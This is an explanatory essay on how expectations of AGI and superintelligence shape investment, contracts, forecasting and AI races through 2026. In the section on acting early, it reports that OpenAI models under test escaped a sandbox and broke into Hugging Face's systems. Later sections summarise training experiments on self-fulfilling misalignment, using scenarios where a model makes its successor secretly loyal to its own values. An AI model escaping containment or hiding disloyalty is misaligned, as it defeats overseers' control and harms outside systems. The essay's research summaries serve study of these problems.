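# How AGI and other systems that do not yet exist shape present strategy and cooperation

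## What it means to act on a system that does not yet exist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For years, companies, governments and individuals have raised money, signed contracts and argued over laws with one or the other in mind, before either existed. Even people who think AGI is a fiction acknowledge that the idea has had such effects. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls the term vague and convenient for those who use it, but argues that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a large American investment in AI infrastructure, and a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

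A system that does not yet exist cannot cause anything, but beliefs about it can. If engineers finish an AGI in 2031, an investor's decision in 2026 will still have been shaped by what the investor believed at the time, and that belief would have had the same influence if the engineers had failed. To explain a present action, we therefore need to know who believed what, how firmly and on what evidence. Whether the belief was true matters when we judge whether the action was wise. A farmer who sows in spring also acts on a harvest that does not yet exist. Planning for AGI differs because the people doing it often disagree about what they are waiting for, while farmers agree on what a harvest is.

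### Three roles in a decision

People can plan around a future system as a prize or a threat. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, announced Stargate alongside the American president and promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Investors put money into data centres now because they expect a reward later, or fear that a rival will collect it.

An agreement can also use a future system as a trigger, an event that brings a duty or right into force. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Because that condition is a probability, the duty would take effect on the basis of someone's estimate,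 perhaps two years before any AGI existed.

Finally, the system can be a party whose later choices matter. In an older post about planning for AGI, OpenAI said it hoped, in the longer term, to use AI to generate new ideas for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Anyone who leaves a job to a future system in this way is betting on how it will behave as well as when it will arrive.

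One system can fill all these roles at once, but different facts about it matter in each. An investor wants to know what the system will be worth. A lawyer cares how the contract describes it and who decides whether it has arrived. A researcher who plans to hand alignment work over to the system needs it to do that work honestly, however valuable or well described it is.

### Forecasts, scenarios, goals and shared expectations

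A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, and it can turn out to be wrong. Son and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both predicted AGI by 2030, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. A scenario is a story about what might happen, even if its author thinks it unlikely. A defence ministry may rehearse the theft of a powerful model that it thinks has a one-in-fifty chance of happening. A goal is something a person or company is trying to bring about. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits the company to trying to build AGI itself.

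A shared expectation is different again, because many people hold it and each knows that the others do. Son spoke at the Stargate announcement in front of the press, so an executive at a rival company learned both what Son expected and that every other rival had heard him. Had he told each of them in private, they would all have had the same forecast, but none would have known what the others were thinking.

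A single statement can serve several of these purposes. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that AI doing AI research would become the determining factor in the pace of progress within the next few years. This is a forecast, but it is also close to a goal, because the company wants such systems for its own researchers. By publishing it, OpenAI also invited everyone else to expect the same. Outsiders weighing the forecast should consider that OpenAI probably knows more about the matter than most forecasters do, but also has more reason than most to want others to believe it.

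### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Researchers often cite a definition that Fortune (2026) describes as stricter than the ones executives use: a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Hanna and Bender report that Microsoft and OpenAI, in a leaked agreement, defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

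These descriptions fit different machines, and a government preparing for "AGI" would need to prepare differently for each. Under the charter's wording, it would prepare for lost wages and income tax, since a system that outperforms people at most paid work will replace much of that work once it is cheap enough. The threshold could also shift. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, pointed out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

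The comparison with a well-educated adult is a test of breadth. A system could fail it because of one odd gap, perhaps in spatial reasoning, while doing most of what accountants do, and a government that waited for a system to pass would help the accountants too late. Building a billion-dollar company is a single event, which one agent with a good idea in a rising market might achieve without much changing for anybody else. The profit threshold depends on prices and competitors as well as ability, so a price war could postpone "AGI" for years with no change in the technology. Talk of systems smarter than humans directs attention to control, and to whether people could still supervise and correct such systems. But Johnson asks which humans this means, at what tasks and with what tools, and nobody can plan a safeguard in detail without answers to those questions.

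So two people who seem to disagree about when AGI will come may just define the term differently and agree entirely about the machines. This happened on a large scale in September 2026.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026) quotes with some irritation in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra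 and Alignment*. He said that the founders had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not turned out that way, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the same post he said that Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were on their way. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) prints the post in full. Huang had already made a similar declaration earlier that year, and then in August had called such milestones "kind of senseless" on an earnings call. TechSpot thought both declarations sounded like attempts to sell chips.

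Others close to the model had different views. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

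A claim with a commercial motive can still be true, and examining the model is a better way to judge this one. The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, did so a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, to the Nilsson employment test, in which it must do the jobs people do for pay. The Society found no generally accepted test and observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one.

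Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions. It did less well on tests that look more like office work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Researchers had not directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities in the proposed tests.

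The Society's comparison also raises the problem of what exactly is being tested. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In the same days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution had not been independently checked when the Society wrote. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra was then used to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one model with the work of several. But the charter's definition uses the plural "systems", and someone planning for AI's effects on the economy has little reason to care how many models share the work.

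Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but Brockman could still be right too, because Walsh was asking about all human cognitive abilities and most definitions require only most of them. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed a test of ten demanding tasks, with success at eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that critics who rely on them are moving the goalposts. On the evidence from September, the charter's standard, which covers most economically valuable work, seems to me the hardest for Astra to have met. It is at least arguable that Astra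 met a looser standard of broad parity with people at cognitive tasks.

Much of the anticipation has meanwhile shifted away from AGI. Son had already said at the Stargate announcement that AGI was not the goal and that superintelligence would follow. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counted two mentions of AGI in the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026, compared with twelve in the charter. Siegler argues that self-improving AI, AI that does the research behind its successors, matters far more than any declaration about AGI, and points out that earlier models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. By late 2026, then, someone who talks about preparing for AGI may mean a product already on sale, a more reliable successor to it, or a superintelligence.

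### Why it can pay to act early

Suppose that a system's arrival would cause a loss of 100 units. Preparing means a certain loss of 5 units but halves the loss from the system's arrival. It must begin years ahead because it involves work such as training inspectors or rebuilding computer networks. If the system arrives with probability *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* without preparation and 5 + 50*p* with it, so preparing is better whenever *p* is above 10%. At 20%, the expected losses are 20 and 15, so preparing reduces the expected loss by 5 even though the system is four times as likely not to arrive as to arrive.

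The argument for preparing now depends on preparation taking years. If it took an afternoon, it would be better to wait and prepare only if the system appeared. The expected loss would then be 20% of 55, or 11, compared with 15 for preparing now. Because preparation takes years, someone who waits for certainty will start too late, and in effect accepts the expected loss of 20 from not preparing.

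The threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent, so it depends heavily on how well the measures work. If they prevented a tenth of the loss instead of half, the system would have to be more than 50% likely to justify them. The definition of the system also matters, because it changes the probability. A planner might give AGI in the charter's sense a 20% chance and superintelligence 8%. If only superintelligence would cause the loss, the planner would spend 5 to save 4 on average, so the preparations would not be worthwhile.

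The calculation also requires knowing how much the preparation will help, and Brockman's interview with Stratechery gives reason for doubt. During 2026, OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote instructions showing their models the right way to do things inside the company. Some of these instructions made Astra perform worse when it arrived. Early that year, OpenAI's engineers had also built a more secure sandbox, a sealed environment for running models, because they expected models that were good at hacking. In July, OpenAI models under test nevertheless escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The interviewer asked why the company had not applied its own models to its defences sooner. Brockman replied that a couple of months earlier might also have been the right time, but that the weaker models available then would have made much less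 progress.

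## Expectations that make themselves true or false

The chance that AGI arrives depends partly on how likely people think it is, because investors and governments consider that likelihood when deciding what to do, and their actions can make AGI more or less likely. People deciding whether preparing for AGI is worthwhile usually treat the chance as fixed, as if it were the chance of a storm. An expectation is self-fulfilling if it causes actions that make it true, and self-defeating if it causes actions that make it false.

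In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) explained the idea with a fictional bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They queue up to withdraw their savings, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton used the term only for beliefs that are false at the start, and pointed out that people who spread such a rumour can later cite the bank's closure as proof that they were right all along. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit.

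In a footnote, Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy". If a radio station forecasts a traffic jam on the coast road, enough drivers may stay at home to keep the road clear. The forecaster then looks foolish, even though the forecast helped listeners. An expert whose warning about a dangerous AI system persuades a company to build better safeguards may look foolish too.

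Merton's definition is hard to apply when nobody can say what was true at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore proposed asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, teaches that pupil better and gets better results, we should ask how the pupil would have done with a teacher who expected little. Biggs called beliefs that pass this test "false or arbitrary". He also required that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what has happened and think their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs would not count it. The wider definition used here does count it, but whether people understand the effects of their beliefs will matter again when we discuss how AI companies describe their own progress.

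### How a promise becomes a requirement

Since the 1990s, sociologists of technology have studied how expectations work in laboratories and industries. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) gave an overview of this field, the sociology of expectations, in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, sums up the sociologists' interest as how promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Expectations matter most early on. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observed that they supply momentum before a product reaches the market, when backers must keep paying although nobody has shown that it is useful.

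The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements. Suppose a laboratory tells a funding body that a new technique could cure a disease within ten years, and the funding body pays for the work. The laboratory then has to show progress towards the cure. Young researchers train in the technique and need jobs that use it. A rival laboratory that preferred another approach has to explain why it is neglecting the promising one. After a few years, many people are obliged to pursue a technique that was optional at first.

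Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, described this as a cycle that can repeat, and thought that repetition may bring promises and actual work closer together, though not always. Governments go through this cycle too. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, report an earlier comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. The scholars who compared the documents argued that such descriptions lock a country in, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

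Investors who believe in the promise of AGI cannot calculate its odds from past cases, because the technology has no precedent. The sociologist Jens Beckert argued in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that "fictional expectations" fill this gap. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) builds on this idea. An expectation is fictional in this sense if it describes events that have not happened, as a novel does, and it may still turn out to be accurate. An investor who pictures a hospital run by AGI in 2035 has such an expectation, and acts as if it will come true. Fictional expectations let people who cannot compute a probability make a decision anyway, and let many of them make the same one.

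### Two opposite beliefs that both prove correct

An AGI project's chance of success can depend heavily on what investors expect. Suppose a company needs outside money to build an AGI. Investors will fund it only if they think the project has at least a 30% chance of success. The project has a 10% chance without their money and a 50% chance with it.

The project has a 10% chance of success without investors' money and a 50% chance with it. Investors fund it if they believe the chance is 50% but not if they believe it is 10%, so either belief makes itself true. Across a hundred similar projects, pessimistic investors would see about ten successes and optimistic investors about fifty, and each group could publish its record as evidence of good judgement. Neither group would be mistaken, so Biggs's word "arbitrary" fits better than Merton's "false". An intermediate forecast would be less accurate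 than either. If investors believed a forecast of 20%, they would not fund the project, and its chance would be 10%. A forecast of 40% would persuade them to fund it, and its chance would be 50%.

Both beliefs can confirm themselves only because the investors' threshold of 30% lies between the chance of success without funding and the chance with it. If funding could raise the chance only to 20%, investors who believed it was 50% would still invest, and four in five projects would fail. Optimism confirms itself in the example because funding leads to progress. Whether it would also do so for AGI is an engineering question that investors' confidence can't settle.

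Until the investors in this example decide, it makes no sense to ask whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. We can only ask which outcome we prefer, and someone who fears AGI might reasonably hope that the investors believe the pessimists.

### When no published forecast is correct

Now suppose the money is certain, so the project has a 50% chance of success if nobody interferes. The government will ban the project if the leading public forecast of success is 40% or higher. A ban would cut the chance to 10%.

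Any single forecast the forecaster publishes will be wrong, even if the forecaster understands the situation perfectly. A forecast of 40% or more brings the ban, which reduces the chance to 10%, while a lower forecast brings no ban and leaves the chance at 50%. A forecast of 50% would be right if it were kept private. The forecaster could also publish two conditional forecasts, 50% without a ban and 10% with one. Both would stay correct whatever the government did, provided that it reacted only to a single overall number.

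The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it, which some social scientists had feared was impossible in general. Palacio-Vera (2023) restates their result in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If *P* is the published forecast and *R*(*P*) is the outcome after everyone has reacted to it, the forecast is correct when *R*(*P*) = *P*. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a *P* exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed bounds and *R* is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast always causes only a small change in the outcome.

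For a single probability, the proof uses the outcome minus the forecast. This difference cannot be negative when the forecast is 0%, because no outcome is below 0%, and it cannot be positive when the forecast is 100%. If the difference changes continuously as the forecast moves from 0% to 100%, it must therefore equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. In the example of the ban, the difference jumps from a little over 10 percentage points just below the threshold to minus 30 at the threshold, without passing through zero. For several quantities at once, the proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

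We can repair the example by letting the government react by degrees. Suppose it ignores forecasts up to 20%. Above that, it tightens its restrictions so that each extra point in the forecast lowers the chance of success by a point, until that chance reaches 10% at a forecast of 60%. Between 20% and 60%, the chance of success is 70% minus the forecast, so a public forecast of 35% is correct. It differs from the unpublished forecast in the drawer because publishing it leads the government to impose restrictions that lower the chance to 35%.

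If a higher forecast only makes a ban gradually more likely, the overall chance of success changes continuously, without the jump in the original example, and a correct forecast exists again. This is true even though a real legislature either passes a ban or does not. A correct forecast can also exist without continuity. In the funding example, the outcome jumps at 30%, but two forecasts are still correct.

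Finding the correct forecast is much harder than proving that one exists. With the government that reacts by degrees, a forecaster who starts at 50% and then always publishes the last outcome will alternate between 50% and 20% without ever reaching the correct forecast of 35%. Palacio-Vera points out that to find the correct forecast directly, the forecaster would have to know every reaction in the system, including how far people will believe the forecast. The proof also does not cover every setting that economists care about. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

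Palacio-Vera's model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a crowd of trackers, a forecaster whom everybody believes can make a forecast correct by publishing it, even if no correct private forecast was possible beforehand. Investors in AI probably behave more like trackers than hermits, since a project that others are funding can hire more people and buy more computers. If so, a famous chief executive's forecast helps bring about what it predicts, and a good track record among such forecasters tells us less about their insight than it would for a weather forecaster.

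### What the spending on AI shows

Company spending on data centres seems to be the best evidence that a belief about future AI is shaping the present. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable to a single year's income, and annual budgets are more useful here. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts planned capital spending in 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion.

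Present revenue could explain only a small part of these budgets. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic at $100 billion by July. If they had paid all of it to the four companies, it would have covered less than a seventh of the budgets.

That comparison is too harsh, because a data centre earns money for years. If we assume that the buildings and equipment last five years on average, the purchases of 2026 cost about $148 billion a year, and $100 billion would cover two-thirds of that. The four companies also sell their own AI products and use the same machines for search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing. But electricity, staff and the purchases of earlier and later years add to the annual cost. Some of the revenue itself depends on expectations. OpenAI took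 in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. So when OpenAI rents computers, its customers cover about half the cost, and the rest has to come from investors, lenders or savings.

Biggs describes an investment bubble as a prophecy that fulfils itself for a while. In Boston after the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors a 50% profit in 45 days from trading international postal coupons. He traded hardly any coupons and paid early investors with later investors' money, and each payment persuaded more people to join. AI companies, unlike Ponzi, have a product that many customers pay for. But the resemblance is close enough to justify asking whether reported AI revenue came from people using the product or from people betting on it.

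Present revenue could justify a good part of the spending. The rest depends on revenue growing a great deal, but that growth need not come from AGI. An executive who thinks AGI is nonsense might still build a data centre to serve the demand for coding assistants, or for fear of being left behind by a rival. Biggs raises a related doubt about one of Merton's own examples. Merton held that white Americans gave Black children worse schools because they believed them to be less intelligent. Biggs suspects that this belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, and questions whether changing it would have improved the schools. Similarly, some investors who talk of AGI would sell if they came to expect merely excellent software, and others would not, but we cannot tell how many from the total budget. Capital spending is therefore strong evidence that companies expect much more demand for computing,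 but weak evidence about which future system they have in mind.

AI spending shows how a promise becomes a contractual requirement. A company that signs a 30-year lease in 2026 will owe rent in the 2050s whatever AI can do by then. If demand disappoints, its managers will have strong reasons to cut prices, look for new uses and keep telling investors that the big returns are still to come. The boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

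The spending also plausibly makes its own justification come true, at least partly. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published evidence that larger models perform better, and Belsunces Gonçalves notes that ChatGPT's success then made the idea more convincing. AI investors therefore had some reason to think that money buys progress, which is the condition on which the funding example depends. Training GPT-6 Astra took an enormous number of processors, which nobody would have bought without high expectations. If expectations had been lower, a model like Astra would probably have come later, though there is no evidence on whether it would have come at all.

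### Deep hype and the corporate essays

Critics of AGI talk accept that expectations have such effects, and object to it for that reason. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Almost nothing that happens in the present can refute such a promise. Ordinary hype can be checked by a known date, as when a company promises a product for next year and people can then see whether it works.

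The argument is strongest in explaining how the promise of AGI stays alive. The paper lists uncertainties about what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. Each gives promoters a way to avoid disappointment. If a date passes, they can revise the definition, and if no profits appear, they can point to a larger market further off. A narrow promise lacks this protection. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of insulin, which has one defined use, so everyone would notice a failure. Other uncertainties concern the consequences of AGI for governance, the economy, geopolitics, ethics and human survival, and here frightening stories draw as much attention as hopeful ones. Meanwhile, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, the largest private funding round by a technology start-up until then.

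The events of 2026 support some of this, and they are a clear example of a goal that recedes as people approach it. By the time OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI, much of the excitement had already moved on to superintelligence.

But Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote that AGI was not technically feasible, that it remained almost entirely speculative, and that deep hype often shapes investment and policy "without delivering tangible progress". Applied to AI, those claims now look wrong. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles and research mathematics are equally tangible. These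 systems are far beyond what a story alone could produce, but they still have limits. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them.

The claim that nobody can check the promises is also too strong. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a 2011 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. People who agree on a definition of AGI will soon be able to check whether it has arrived by then, though neither outcome would prove a single 50% forecast wrong. Larger sets of forecasts can be scored, and when Todd scored 18 months of them, he found that almost everyone had expected too little.

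A deeper difficulty is that we would expect to see vague definitions, shifting dates and unclear profits whether AGI were impossible or five years away. An observer who had listed these uncertainties in 2020 would have learned a lot about how companies raise money but very little about what their machines would do in 2026. Deep hype describes how people keep a promise going, but finding out whether the promise is empty requires examining the technology.

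Barkett avoids this problem by making no claim about whether the companies' predictions are true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* compares two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which is about a thousand words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which is about ten times as long. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but Barkett finds the same moves in both essays. Each author acknowledges the dangers of grand prediction and then makes grand predictions. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, admits to risks without changing his conclusion, and describes a future that needs companies like his own while hardly mentioning his company.

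Rival companies have good reason to sound different from each other. If their leaders make the same case anyway, Barkett argues, the likely cause is their shared position as private developers of a technology that could affect everybody, rather than their personalities. This is why Barkett calls the rhetoric "compulsory". Amodei's essay, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, but then forecasts a doubled human lifespan and the cure of most mental illness.

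Barkett observes that Altman reduces the history of modern AI to the words "deep learning worked". That makes the result of many choices, by investors who could have put their money elsewhere, sound like a fact of nature. If readers accept this account, they will think the belief in AGI reflected where history was going, and overlook how the belief helped to fund AI's development. Biggs thinks a true self-fulfilling prophecy requires exactly this misunderstanding. People inside the companies, who raise the money and know what it buys, are less likely to make the mistake than people who only read the essays.

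Progress in 2026 does not weaken Barkett's argument as it weakens the claim that AGI is infeasible, because a correct prediction can still be presented misleadingly. The weak point is the word "compulsory", since two essays in the same genre, published within weeks of each other, are thin evidence that company leaders must present AGI as inevitable. Barkett grants that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, and has no evidence about how readers responded. OpenAI's chief scientist also called for voluntary slowdowns just after Astra's release, which treats the pace of AI as something that people choose. If a company's position forced its leaders to present AGI as inevitable, we would not expect one of them to say this at such a moment. Barkett has identified a strong habit of speech, but leaders can evidently break it. Whether the habit also serves the companies'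 power, as both critics charge, is a separate question.

### Text that shapes the models it describes

All the effects described so far depend on people hearing a prediction and acting on it, which Merton thought was necessary. But a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous collection of text, some of it about AI. If much of that text describes machines that lie, seize power or resist being switched off, a model may learn that this is how an AI behaves, and then behave that way when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment. There is plenty of such text. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why gloomy stories about AI have done so well in the media, and such stories were common in science fiction long before language models existed.

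Here researchers with enough computers can run the test that Biggs asks for by training the same model twice on different text, whereas nobody can rerun the investment boom with more pessimistic investors. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by present standards. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (fragments of words) of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material.

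The researchers compared four versions of a language model. The baseline learned from the ordinary text. For the filtered version, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the web text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI always misbehaves in the documents added for one version and always behaves well in those added for the other. The invented documents included news articles, research papers, stories and film plots.

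Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so that they could test whether the effect would spread. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action before any further training.

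| Training text | Questions matched by invented documents | Questions without such documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary web writing about AI seems to lead these models to make worse choices. Filtering it out lowered the share of bad choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, friendly or hostile, so this comparison cannot show that the hostile writing caused the worse choices.

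Adding more stories of misbehaviour tests the hypothesis more directly, and it had only a small effect. Bad choices rose by 6 points on the matched questions and did not rise on the others. A model guessing at random between two options would choose badly half the time, so a rate of 51% does not show a strong tendency to misbehave. Stories of good behaviour had a far larger effect, which extended to situations the stories did not cover.

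Before releasing a model, companies give it further training, known as post-training, to turn it into a helpful assistant. When Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training, the benefit of the good stories lasted. Under an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the baseline too, though not as well as the one trained on good stories. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it.

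That weakens the case for asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI. But when the researchers added the stories of misbehaviour only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm survived post-training. Good stories also worked when added late. The finished model made bad choices 15.2% of the time when good stories were added only in the last 1% of the initial training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The models trained on good stories scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

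The stories of AI behaving well often show an AI that considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and decides against it. A model that has never read about such temptations does not learn how to refuse them, which may be why removing text worked less well than adding it. The experiment therefore gives writers on AI risk little reason to keep quiet, but it gives companies a good reason to add accounts of AI behaving well to their training data, which costs far less than filtering text from the web.

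These results have several limitations. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced processor, so the team could not repeat its runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Choosing an answer in a quiz is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task with real tools, and models of this size cannot do such tasks. The post-training was simple. It did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on, and its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests from users rather than power-seeking by the model. Finally, models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing unsafe code, sometimes start to misbehave in other ways too, and the good stories did not prevent this.

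Anthropic has tried something similar on larger models. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), reports experiments on older versions of Claude, the company's main model. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted. Training models on stories of AI systems behaving well, and on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

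When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in a test, its score on that test improved, but separate audits of its behaviour showed no improvement. The model had apparently learned what to do in one kind of situation without learning anything more general. The training that did carry over to other situations gave the model reasons, or a picture of what a good AI is like. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that good stories improved answers in situations the stories had not covered. A company therefore cannot trust a good score on a test whose questions resemble the model's training material.

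Even the more promising methods have limits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. What people write about future AI can influence how it behaves, and good examples seem to have more influence than bad ones. But nobody has yet shown that this influence holds in the situations that matter most, when a capable system works for days with little supervision and faces a temptation that no story described.

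## How belief in a rival's future system can start a race

A government that expects a rival to build a powerful AI system may start building one itself, even if it would rather that nobody did. The rival sees this and speeds up, which seems to confirm the first government's fear. The expectation can therefore start the race, just as the depositors' belief that Merton's bank would fail caused it to fail.

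*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. A country that races refuses rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Ordinary commercial rivalry is milder because the company that comes second can still make money. Rivalry becomes a race when people believe that whoever builds the system first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination".

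This idea reached American policy in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI. In November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz, a writer at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that people who had spoken earlier of an AI race usually did not make clear whether the prize was world domination or just a bigger market share.

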